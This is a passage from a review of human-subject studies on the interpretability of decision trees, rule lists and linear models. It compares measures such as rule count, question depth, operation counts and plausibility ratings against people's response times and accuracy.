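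The study introduces a measure called question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf that someone needs to answer a question. The basic tree first tests whether an animal gives milk. If so, it is a mammal. Otherwise the tree tests for feathers, which identify birds, and then for fins, which identify fish. Separating reptiles, amphibians, insects and molluscs takes two more tests. The tree has 7 leaves and a depth of 5, but classifying a cow has a question depth of 1. For the 101 animals in the data, the expected path length is about 2.5. A larger version adds three leaves near the bottom, which do not affect someone classifying a cow.

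Piltaver and colleagues compared each person's answers to questions that differed in only one respect. For example, they compared questions of different depths while keeping the number of leaves and branches the same or nearly the same. In the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer to answer in 13 of 18 comparisons and were rated significantly harder in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker. The gap between question depth and number of leaves was smaller in the validation and discovery tasks, because these require reading more of the tree.

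An earlier pilot study with 18 people had suggested the same. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver and colleagues report that response time correlated with the number of leaves at 0.42 to 0.66, depending on the task, and with question depth at 0.61 to 0.94.

Some of the effect of question depth in the explanation task comes from the survey form, because participants had to select an answer for every property on the path. Each selection took an estimated 1 to 2.5 seconds, based on the pilot study. The classification task required only one selection at any depth, so the extra time for deeper leaves must have gone into reading the tree.

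As in the experiments with aliens, errors depended more on the task than on the size of the model. People classified animals correctly 98% of the time but found the unusual property 73% of the time. Accuracy fell with question depth in every task except classification, but the decline wasn't statistically significant.

Negation had a larger effect than question depth, the number of leaves or the number of branches. People were slower and made more mistakes when they had to check a negated statement than a positive one. Two rules with the same number of tests can therefore differ in difficulty because one contains a "not".

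### Tree depth and branching

Piltaver and colleagues didn't analyse the effect of tree depth on response time, because they had too few pairs of trees that differed only in depth. But they asked people to compare two trees with 9 leaves, one with a depth of 2 and the other 4. The average preference was only 0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3. About a third saw no difference, and those who saw more than a slight difference were split about equally between the two trees.

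Participants also rated 11 trees for how easy they were to understand. The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating of difficulty, the number of nodes 0.88 and tree depth 0.57. Piltaver and colleagues also added up the depths of all the leaves, which gives the total number of tests over all the rules in the tree. This sum had a correlation of 0.74.

With only 11 trees, these correlations are imprecise, and the true value for tree depth could be anywhere from about zero to 0.87. They are also based on people's opinions, not their performance. Still, the ratings support using leaf count for small trees and give no reason to prefer depth.

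Piltaver and colleagues propose weighting the depth of each leaf by the share of the data that reaches it, then adding these values to get the expected path length. They report no correlation for this measure, but they argue that their results favour trees that put the most common cases near the top, which shortens the expected path length.

The experiment also helps answer whether a node with several branches counts as one step for a reader, which the benchmarks left open. When the other properties stayed the same, more branches per node made people slower on all but the trivial questions. But more branches also tend to make a tree shallower. In the pilot study, which didn't separate the two effects, the correlations with branching were only slightly negative. This suggests that people save time on the shorter path but lose it again at each node. So measuring path length alone probably makes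 trees with many branches look easier than they are.

### Who does the reading

Experts did better than students in three of the four tasks:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to classify | 13 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| Correct answers, explanation task | 96% | 83% |
| Correct answers, discovery task | 89% | 64% |

The two groups did equally well in the validation task. The gap in correct answers was largest in the discovery task, which Piltaver and colleagues say requires more than a basic knowledge of classification trees. A study that uses only students could therefore overstate how hard a tree is for an analyst, and they warn about this kind of bias. Researchers who test a tree on colleagues and then give it to the public are just as likely to understate how hard it is.

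### The same model in another form

Counts don't measure differences that come from how a model is laid out on the page. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a classifier. Participants classified cases, checked statements about the classifier and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent, while the researchers measured their speed, accuracy and confidence. Decision tables did better than trees and rules. The tables were single-hit, meaning that exactly one entry applies to each case. The participants were business students who had never used any of the three formats, so the result may not apply to people who work with trees every day.

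In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) changed the layout of rules while keeping the rules themselves, and so the number of rules and tests, the same. When rules are written as ordinary text, the test for age may be at the start of one rule and at the end of the next. Yuan and colleagues gave each feature its own column, so that a reader could look down the age column to see which rules mention it. They also tried replacing the text of each test with a small graphic showing the range of values. In an online experiment, the columns greatly reduced response times, the graphics reduced them moderately, and neither made people less accurate.

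Participants' ratings in the study of animal trees also suggest that presentation can matter as much as size. On the scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92.

Differences in layout make it harder to compare studies. The figure of one second per line comes from a single interface, with inputs in blue and outputs in orange, which the researchers chose because it worked well in pilot studies. A line might take less time to read in a better layout, and 15 rules in columns might be faster to use than 10 in ordinary text.

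### Letting response times choose the tree

If no count is reliable for every task and reader, researchers can instead choose a model by how quickly people use it. Lage, Ross and colleagues tried this with decision trees in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). They trained 500 trees for each dataset and set a minimum accuracy of 95% for data on whether mushrooms are poisonous and 80% for census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They then looked for the tree that people could simulate fastest.

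Their human interpretability score for a tree and an input is

maximum time − average response time

or zero if the average exceeds the maximum. The response time is how long people take to work out the tree's prediction for that input. If the maximum is 60 seconds and people need 20 seconds on average, the score is 40. The score for the whole tree is the average over a sample of inputs. It rewards speed alone, so the participants have to be accurate for it to mean anything.

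Before involving any people, Lage and colleagues checked whether common proxies rank trees similarly. They compared the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes and the number of features in the whole tree. They took the best tree by each proxy and looked up its rank by the others. Some of these trees ranked far down by another proxy, even though all the trees met the same standard of accuracy. A researcher who minimises the wrong proxy can therefore miss the tree that readers would find easiest.

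They also compared measuring the wrong proxy precisely, on 1,000 inputs, with measuring the right proxy on only a few inputs, as one has to with human volunteers. The second often led to a better choice of tree. This supports testing a few examples on people, provided that the time people take is a good measure of what matters.

Testing all 500 trees on people would be too expensive, so the program used people's times on tested trees to estimate how long they would need for untested trees that relied on similar features. It then chose the next tree to test, favouring trees with low or very uncertain estimates. It updated the estimates after each round. The search ran for ten rounds on each dataset, with eight questions about one tree in each round.

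The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data. Response times fell as the search went on. The search ended with trees that had few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and with trees that used few features for the census data. The program used only the response times, not these counts. Lage and colleagues conclude that different notions of interpretability matter for different datasets.

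This is weak evidence for that conclusion. Lage and colleagues ran the search with people only once per dataset, and a different starting tree might have led to a different result. None of the differences in response time was statistically significant. The participants also had more practice by the later rounds. The researchers checked the effect of practice with just one person, who repeated the same quiz ten times and became only about 2 seconds faster, which is less than the improvement during the search.

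The interface could also explain why the number of features mattered for the census data. Participants saw a table listing the value of each feature that the tree used. Trees with fewer features had shorter tables, which make values quicker to find whatever the shape of the tree.

At the end of each search, participants also answered questions about two trees that were the best by a proxy. They took about as long as they did with the trees that the search had found. A researcher who already knew which proxy suited the task would thus have gained little from searching with people. The advantage of the search is that the researcher doesn't have to know this in advance.

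Lage and colleagues originally planned to use Mechanical Turk, but response times there varied too much. In a pilot study, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds per question with a tree of medium average path length, and 24 others took 30.9 seconds with a tree whose paths were long. With samples of this size, a real difference of 7 seconds could easily go undetected. A full search with similar samples would have cost about $1,000. Using the same few researchers throughout reduced the variation, but their speed is weak evidence of how long anyone else would take.

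### Which counts predicted time or errors

None of these experiments found a count that reliably predicted errors. Several counts predicted response time:

| Count | Range tested | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 to 10 | about 1 second per rule |
| Number of leaves | 3 to 11 | slower, except on trivial questions |
| Tests needed for the answer (question depth) | 1 to 7 | slower in most comparisons |
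| Cognitive chunks | 1 to 5 | about 6 seconds per chunk |
| Repeated conditions | 2 to 5 | no significant effect |

The number of tests on the relevant path is the best guide for a single prediction, and expected path length is the average of that number over the data. The number of leaves has more support for tasks that involve the whole tree than for single predictions. Tree depth is one of the most widely used measures, but it has the least support of the common counts for trees.

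This helps decide between the two trees compared at the start. Tree B, the chain, has a depth of 5 and the balanced tree A has a depth of 3, but B has fewer leaves and a much shorter expected path length, so most people would probably use it faster. People who have to follow one of B's longest paths would still be better off with A.

The measured times can also help set the penalty for each rule, which users of CORELS and similar programs have to choose. Suppose a designer would give up a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy to save the reader one second. If a rule takes about a second to read, the penalty should be about 0.001. The earlier examples used 0.01, which means giving up a full percentage point to save a second, and that would be hard to justify for a medical diagnosis. This is only a rough guide, because the rules about aliens were more complicated than those in CORELS, and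 saving a second may matter less than improving the reader's understanding.

These figures may also not hold for much larger models. The experiments stopped at 10 rules and 11 leaves, but the multi-branch trees in the benchmark averaged about twice as many leaves. People may start to skim or give up at that size, and then the time per rule would no longer be constant and accuracy could fall.

The participants were students, computing researchers, and online workers who had passed a test of logical rules. Most of them answered questions about aliens and animals, with nothing at stake. None of the studies timed doctors or loan officers using a model in their own field, where background knowledge might help them follow some long rules and make them reluctant to accept some short ones.

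## When people judge longer models to be better

Timed experiments measure what people can do with a model. Researchers can also ask people which of two models they prefer or find more convincing, and people sometimes choose the longer one.

### A rheumatologist and a pruned tree

In an early example, a program called ASSISTANT learned decision trees for diagnosing rheumatic diseases from patient records and pruned them to make them more accurate. *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999) reports that a specialist who evaluated the trees found many of them "unnatural", although they were significantly more accurate than medical experts. One complaint was that they didn't give enough information. The researchers explained the pruning and encouraged the specialist to put some of the missing branches back. This made the trees less accurate, but the specialist preferred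 the larger trees.

Lavrač takes this account from a chapter by Ivan Bratko, and it reports only one specialist's opinion. The specialist had also chosen which branches to restore, and may have liked the larger trees partly for that reason. Lavrač adds that physicians often dislike pruned trees because the trees use too few of a patient's characteristics, but gives no numbers.

Her own group had a similar experience with CN2, a program that learns rules. They used it to choose among eight possible diagnoses based on 16 attributes of each patient. One rule diagnosed crystal-induced synovitis, an inflammation of the joints, in men over 46 with psoriasis and more than three painful joints. The expert found that many of the rules left out information needed for a diagnosis. The researchers then gave the program a specialist's knowledge of which symptoms typically occur together, such as certain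 kinds of joint pain and long morning stiffness, but the expert was only slightly more satisfied with the new rules.

According to Lavrač, physicians preferred the explanations of a naive Bayes classifier, which uses every available attribute. For each attribute value v, the explanation shows how strongly it supports a diagnosis c, measured in bits:

log₂ P(c | v) − log₂ P(c)

P(c) is the share of all patients who have the diagnosis, and P(c | v) is the share among patients with that attribute value. If 10% of all patients have a disease and 40% of patients with swollen joints have it, swollen joints count for 2 bits in favour. If only 5% of patients under 30 have it, being under 30 counts for 1 bit against. The doctor sees all the evidence for and against, with the totals. With 16 attributes, this explanation has up to 16 entries, so it scores worse on any measure of size than a path with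 three tests.

Izza and colleagues argued that unnecessary tests could distract a doctor, but these doctors asked for more information. The two are compatible if they concern different questions. A short sufficient reason guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other findings are, but a doctor deciding whether to believe that prediction may want to see those findings too.

### Students, subjects and size

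*User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability* (Allahyari and Lavesson, 2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models of either labour agreements or contact lens prescriptions. Several programs that learn trees or rules produced the models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that the students found larger models more comprehensible for the labour data and smaller ones for the lens data. Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference to prior knowledge. They expected the students to know about labour agreements but not how to prescribe lenses, and suggest that extra steps and attributes may help readers who know the subject.

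Two datasets are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from that of other differences between them. The results for the animal trees also count against this explanation. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), who designed the survey of these trees, wrote that earlier surveys had found a poor match between simple measures of complexity and the comprehensibility of trees. In their survey, however, the average difficulty rating rose almost in step with the number of leaves. Most people know a good deal about animals, so familiarity with a subject isn't enough to make them favour larger trees.

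In the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Freitas (2014) reviews other researchers' work and argues that size is an incomplete measure of comprehensibility, mainly because it describes a model's form but not its meaning. For example, a rule that predicts pneumonia from a cough and a fever is the same length as one that predicts it from the patient's initials and the day of the week.

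### Rules that separate and rules that describe

Fürnkranz and colleagues give a reason someone might prefer a longer rule to an equally accurate short one. "If an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but it leaves out most of what elephants are like. A longer rule would add that they are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Short rules of this kind are called discriminative, and the longer ones are called characteristic.

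Most rule-learning programs look for discriminative rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the output of a conventional program with that of a version whose search favours rules that keep covering many positive cases. Each produced a rule list for recognising poisonous mushrooms:

| | Conventional search | Altered search |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Total tests | 13 | 35 |
| First rule predicts "poisonous" if | the odour is foul | the veil is white, the gills are close together, there are no bruises, there is one ring, and the stalk is silky above it |

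Both lists pick out all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The list from the altered search has fewer rules, but the conventional one has fewer tests in total. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules more convincing, but this is their own impression, and a mushroom picker might well prefer to rely on smell.

### How the crowd experiments worked

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments on plausibility. They call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they define by how few mistakes people make when applying a model to new cases.

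The rules came from four datasets, about poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths by country, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted subjects that people would understand but not know well enough to check the rules from memory. For the last three datasets, they took most of the conditions a rule could use from categories in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. One rule predicts a low risk of traffic accidents in countries that speak Serbo-Croatian and were established in 2006.

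Fürnkranz and colleagues generated pairs of rules in two ways. First, they used a program to list all rules with up to five items that met minimum levels of accuracy and coverage, and paired rules that correctly classified at least one of the same cases. Second, they used another program that started from a single case and learned two rules for it, one with the conventional search and one with the altered search. They selected 158 pairs, most of which had a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. In most pairs, the two rules were also about equally accurate.

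Raters saw both rules in random order and compared their plausibility on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The instructions defined "plausible" with dictionary phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable". They also said that the rules might be wrong and that raters didn't have to check the facts.

The raters were online workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, who earned 7 cents per judgement. They first had to pass a quiz in which some pairs showed the same rule twice with its conditions in a different order, so the right answer was no preference. Across all five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 valid judgements.

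### Rule length and plausibility

The first experiment compared raters' preferences with the difference in length between the two rules. The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means raters tended to prefer the longer rule. Bold marks statistically significant results.

| Dataset | Rule pairs | Judgements | People | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 93 | 0.05 |
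| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 41 | **0.20** |
| Films | 32 | 160 | 40 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 84 | **0.37** |

Raters preferred longer rules on two datasets and did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any. This is evidence against the assumption that short rules are more convincing, but it doesn't show that people generally prefer long rules.

The mushroom data gave the strongest result but supplied the fewest pairs, only 10. These were chosen to cover every difference in length from one test to five, so one or two unusual pairs could have had a large effect. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible because it smelled of anise, while the long rule used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. People may have rejected smell as a reason, regardless of the number of tests. Collecting 25 judgements per pair reduces the uncertainty about those 10 pairs, but not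 about mushroom rules in general.

An earlier study by Paulheim suggests the opposite. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote some of its rules about cities. The highly rated ones have one test, such as having hosted the Summer Olympics, and the poorly rated ones have two, such as having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The tests differ in content as well as number, so these examples can't establish whether length affects the ratings either.

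### Why raters might favour longer rules

A possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. In their study, 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

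People who prefer a longer rule aren't necessarily committing the conjunction fallacy. Adding a condition can't make an event more probable, but it can make a rule more accurate. "Patients with a cough and a fever have pneumonia" may be right more often than "patients with a cough have pneumonia", although it applies to fewer people. The fallacy would explain the preference only if raters misunderstood what the extra conditions do.

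Fürnkranz and colleagues tested for one such misunderstanding. In everyday language, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues, so some raters may have thought that each "and" made a rule apply to more cases. A second group of raters therefore got extra test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could never all be true at once. To pass, they had to prefer the other rule.

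With these questions, the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for quality of living, and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. So misreading "and" may explain the preference for longer rules on the city data, but not most of it on the mushroom data. The conditions in the city rules may have been easier to misread than properties of a mushroom because they are often categories, like friends and colleagues in the example.

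The test questions also raised the share of people who failed the quiz, from 11% to 31% for the city data and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom data. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so their understanding of "and" may not explain the change in preferences.

The third experiment used the film data to test how people respond to information about a rule's quality. A rule's confidence is the share of the cases it covers that it predicts correctly, and its support measures how many cases back it up. When raters saw these figures, they tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (τ = 0.24), but support had no significant effect. When they didn't see the figures, neither was related to their preferences.

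In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule, about English-language films from 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The standard error of the second figure is almost 7 percentage points, so the difference is well within sampling error. Longer rules often fit the data better but cover fewer cases. If readers ignore support, showing them confidence will therefore tend to make long rules look better than they are.

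The fourth experiment examined the content of the tests by having other raters judge how relevant each attribute or condition was to the outcome. In the mushroom data, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant attribute had the higher score (τ = 0.27), while the average relevance of the attributes had a weak negative correlation with preference (−0.11). For quality of living, the relevance of the conditions was positively correlated with preference, using either the maximum (0.31) or the average (0.29). Attribute relevance had no effect for traffic deaths, but those scores came from only six people.

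These results suggest that a single convincing test can make a rule plausible. A longer rule is more likely to include one, which could explain some of the preference for length. If so, a designer could make a short rule just as acceptable by choosing a more convincing test.

The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules with conditions they recognise. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated recognition using PageRank, which measures how central a page is in a network of links, in this case those between Wikipedia articles. PageRank had no significant relationship with plausibility, but this may only mean that it is a poor measure of what people recognise.

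They also describe an earlier finding that people trust a rule more if its conditions belong together. For example, one rule predicts a high quality of living in cities that are European capitals of culture and have many book publishers. People find it more acceptable than another two-condition rule that replaces the publishers with many airlines founded in the city. Gabriel and colleagues (2014) changed a rule learner to favour related conditions, and the resulting models were not much less accurate.

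All the raters in the five experiments were online workers, and Fürnkranz and colleagues list the lack of experts as a limitation. The experiments therefore can't confirm the reports about doctors.

### Cognitive biases in reading rules

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) discuss twenty biases that might distort how people interpret rules. They chose biases connected with properties such as a rule's length, the order of its conditions, its confidence and support, and words such as "and", "or" and "not". The evidence comes from psychology, mostly from tasks unrelated to machine learning, and Kliegr and colleagues say that experiments on rules are still needed.

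One relevant habit is looking for confirmation. In an experiment by Wason, people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers increase, but people struggled to find it, presumably because they mainly proposed sequences that fitted their own guess. A doctor checking a learned rule for pneumonia might similarly think of pneumonia patients who fit it and forget healthy people who fit it too.

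Some biases would make longer rules less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion can make people believe the conclusion less. A rule with one strong test and four weak ones could therefore be less convincing than a rule with only the strong test.

To stop people neglecting sample size, Kliegr and colleagues recommend presenting frequencies, such as "80 out of 100 films", instead of percentages, because psychologists have found that this reduces errors. The third crowd experiment gives some reason to doubt this remedy, since raters saw the numbers of films and still paid no measurable attention to support. But they also saw the percentages, so the experiment wasn't a proper test.

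### Agreement with domain knowledge

People sometimes object to a short rule because of what it says, regardless of its length. Suppose a bank's model contains the rule "if the applicant earns more than €80,000, refuse the loan". The rule has only one test, but a loan officer would reject it because a higher income should make a loan safer. The officer might accept "if the applicant earns more than €80,000 and owes more than €900,000, refuse the loan", even though it is twice as long.

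Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, call this quality justifiability and treat it separately from accuracy and comprehensibility. They introduce a measure of justifiability and apply it to models of credit risk and of customers who switch to another company. Fürnkranz and colleagues define the more justifiable of two models as the one that violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. A constraint can concern the direction of an effect, as with income, or a preference for certain groups of variables.

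Programs can take such constraints into account while learning. Pazzani and colleagues (2001), cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, found that experts were more willing to accept rules in which every effect had the expected direction. Pazzani's group then changed a rule learner to ignore attribute values that generally point to a different outcome from the one the rule predicts.

A rule with the wrong direction may still describe the data correctly. If the few high earners in the bank's records all had enormous debts, refusing high earners would have worked well on past applicants. Because the rule is short, the loan officer can see immediately what is wrong with it, so the low count helps even though the officer rejects the model.

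Experts can also be wrong. The trees that the rheumatologist called unnatural were more accurate than medical experts, so agreement with an expert can't replace a test of accuracy.

Readers also have to understand what a rule's features mean before they can compare the rule with what they know. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a loan refused for "insufficient income" or for "low character". Either reason could be written as a rule with one test, but applicants would find the second much harder to understand. The study develops a questionnaire to measure how well people understand individual features, which could supplement counts that treat all features alike.

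### Liking a model and being able to use it

A defender of size counts can reply that liking a model is different from being able to use it. None of the crowd experiments asked people to apply a rule, so a preference for longer rules doesn't contradict the finding that longer rule sets take more time to use. Kliegr and colleagues, who favour plausibility as a measure of interpretability, concede that people may find a rule plausible without understanding it correctly. They want perceived plausibility to match how well the data support the rule.

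A program designed only to produce rules that readers like could easily miss that target. It could add a test that sounds relevant but changes no predictions. It could also choose a long rule that is right in 19 of 20 cases (95%) over a short one that is right in 900 of 1,000 (90%), although with so few cases the long rule's true accuracy could easily be lower than the short rule's. If the preference on the city data came from misreading "and", lengthening the rules would exploit that mistake.

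Acceptance still matters, because a doctor who finds a tree unconvincing may not use it, even if others can follow it quickly. Plausibility ratings help predict whether people will accept a model, and timed tasks measure whether they can work out its predictions. Checking a model against known constraints shows whether it fits what experts believe, and can be done without human readers once the constraints are written down.

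Testing whether people also make better decisions with a model requires what Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation. In the rheumatology case, the researchers could have asked several specialists to diagnose new patients, some with the pruned trees and others with the enlarged ones. If the enlarged trees had led to better diagnoses despite their lower accuracy, the preference for them would have been a good reason to use them.

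## Measures meant to work across model families

The counts described so far apply to rules and trees. A hospital choosing a model may also be considering a linear model, a set of curves or a list of typical patients, and it would help to know which its staff could use most easily.

Counting parts can't show which of two different kinds of model is easier to interpret, because the parts have no common unit. Ten rules, ten coefficients and ten prototypes (typical examples that a model compares with new cases) give the same count, but a reader uses each kind of part differently. Using a rule means checking a few conditions. Using a coefficient means multiplying it by a feature's value and adding the result to a total. Using a prototype means judging how closely a new case resembles it.

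Many researchers therefore compare only models of the same kind. Murali Krishnan and Hougen computed their interpretability score only for models that yield rules, so they left out logistic and LASSO regression. But SR4-Fit models can contain linear terms as well as rules, and the score doesn't include those terms. Barceló and colleagues did compare model families, but their method ranks each family as a whole and can't determine whether a particular tree is more interpretable than a particular linear model.

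### Counting operations

One candidate for a common unit is the operation, an elementary step in computing a prediction. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) count the operations a model performs on a given input and use the total as a proxy for the work a person would have to do. They rewrote the prediction code of a standard software library to record every step, and separated arithmetic steps from Boolean ones, which have a yes-or-no result.

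Their example is a decision tree in which one input goes through five tests and another through ten. Each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and deciding which branch to take. Two more operations occur once per prediction, presumably to recognise the leaf and read its label. The path with five tests therefore takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations, and the path with ten takes 3 × 10 + 2 = 32.

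Among trees, the operation count ranks paths exactly as the number of tests does, so it is useful only for comparing trees with other kinds of model. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network repeats a similar calculation for each of its units. Both perform the same number of operations for every input, whereas a tree's count depends on the path the input takes.

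Friedler and colleagues tested the count on 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant saw a tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. For each model, they worked out its prediction for one input, then its prediction after one feature changed. The models came from artificial datasets with two, four or eight features, and all were at least 99% accurate. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition correctly and confirmed that they had answered as well as they could.

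| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give 50% on either task. People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or the network on both tasks. They did better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input, but the difference on the original input wasn't significant. On the changed input, people using the network did not do significantly better than guessing.

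The result for trees is more striking because, in three of the four datasets, the true boundary between "yes" and "no" was a slanted line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A logistic regression can represent such a boundary directly, while a tree has to approximate it with a staircase. The trees therefore described the data awkwardly, but participants only had to follow one path at a time. A task that required them to explain the whole model might well have favoured logistic regression.

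### What the operation count predicts

In the same study, people took longer as the number of operations increased, most clearly when working out the prediction for the original input. Accuracy fell clearly only for trees, although the paper's abstract reports a general decline. Friedler and colleagues suggest that logistic regression and neural networks may each have covered too narrow a range of operation counts to show a trend. Those two ranges also didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type.

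The worksheets suggest another reason for doubt. The paper describes the network as having one hidden layer of three units, but the example worksheet has participants compute two layers of three units before the final answer. With two features, this requires 18 multiplications, compared with 2 for a logistic regression. If the worksheet is typical, participants did many times more arithmetic for the network, but their share of correct answers on the original input was only four percentage points lower.

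The worksheets also made it likely that time would rise with the operation count. Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram, but for the other two models they filled in a box for each product and each total. Filling in more boxes takes longer, whether or not the model is harder to understand. Friedler and colleagues therefore describe their results as assessing "a combination of our representations together with the models".

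A reader who understands a model can also skip some of the steps. The logistic regression worksheet ends by converting the total into a probability and comparing it with 0.5, which is unnecessary because the probability exceeds 0.5 whenever the total is above zero. When one feature changes, the reader can multiply the change by that feature's weight and add the result to the old total, even if the model has eight features. The operation count includes the full calculation in both cases. It measures the work of carrying out a procedure, which people can do correctly without knowing why it works.

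### Measuring how a model behaves

In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) measure how a model's predictions respond to the features, regardless of how the model is built. They split the model into the average prediction, a main effect for each feature, and a remainder. A main effect is a curve that shows how the prediction changes on average as the feature increases. The remainder comes from interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

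They propose three measures:

- **Number of features used.** A program replaces a feature's value with one from another case and checks whether the prediction changes. If it changes for any of the cases tried, the feature counts as used.
- **Interaction strength.** This is the squared error of approximating the model with the average and the curves, divided by the squared error of using the average alone. It is zero if there are no interactions.
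- **Main-effect complexity.** This is the number of parameters needed to approximate a curve with straight segments that explain at least 95% of its variation. The figure for the whole model is an average in which curves with more variation count for more.

Main-effect complexity counts every slope and every intercept except the first, so a single sloping line has a complexity of 1 and two sloping segments have a complexity of 3.

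A small function shows how the measures work. Suppose that a model has four features, w, x, y and z, which vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. It predicts

x + 2 × abs(y) + x × z

where abs(y) is the size of y without its sign. Changing w never affects the prediction, so the number of features used is 3.

Because z is zero on average, the term x × z has no effect on the curve for x, which is a straight line. Likewise, x is zero on average, so the curve for z is flat. The curve for y is a V. The curves for x and y each have a variance of 1/3, and the interaction x × z has a variance of 1/9. The interaction strength is therefore

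(1/9) / (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9) = 1/7, or about 0.14

The main-effect complexity is 1 for x and 3 for y. Their curves vary equally, so the weighted average is 2. The curve for z is flat, so it has no weight.

Raising z raises the prediction when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative, but someone who saw only the curves would think that z doesn't matter. A reader can tell from an interaction strength of 0.14 that the curves leave something out, but not that z is involved.

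A model can score as simple on these measures even if it belongs to a family usually considered opaque. Molnar and colleagues searched several families for models to predict wine quality, which experts had rated from 0 to 10. One of the models they found was a support vector machine, a type that researchers usually treat as a black box. It used all 11 features but had a main-effect complexity of 1 and an interaction strength of 0, so it behaved almost exactly like a linear model. Its average error was 0.58 points. The most accurate model reduced that to 0.41, but had a main-effect complexity of 4.2 and an interaction strength of 0.64.

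A model that is easy to read can also score badly. One example is the machine that fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open. If each valve is open half the time, independently of the other, neither has any effect on average. The curves then explain none of the variation in the model's output and the interaction strength is 1, although the rule fits in a sentence. In the paper's results for superconducting materials, a tree of depth 2 had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest using all 81 features. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can have high scores because the measures aren't based on a model's structure.

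They argue that low scores make plots of a model more reliable and compact. In their simulation, the curves for individual cases differed more from the average curve as interactions grew stronger. This supports using interaction strength as a warning that plots may be unreliable. But the paper reports no experiment with people, so it doesn't establish that people learn more from a model with lower scores.

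### Coefficients and curves

For linear models, the usual proxy for interpretability is the number of non-zero coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total to test whether fewer coefficients help people. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate New York apartment prices.

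The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were identical, so only the presentation differed between groups. In the first experiment, about 250 people saw each of the four versions and another 252 had no model.

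Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, those who saw a model with two visible coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following the model would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate than the participants'.

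The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the unusual layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that such apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the coefficients were also better at correcting mistakes in the third experiment, where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model.

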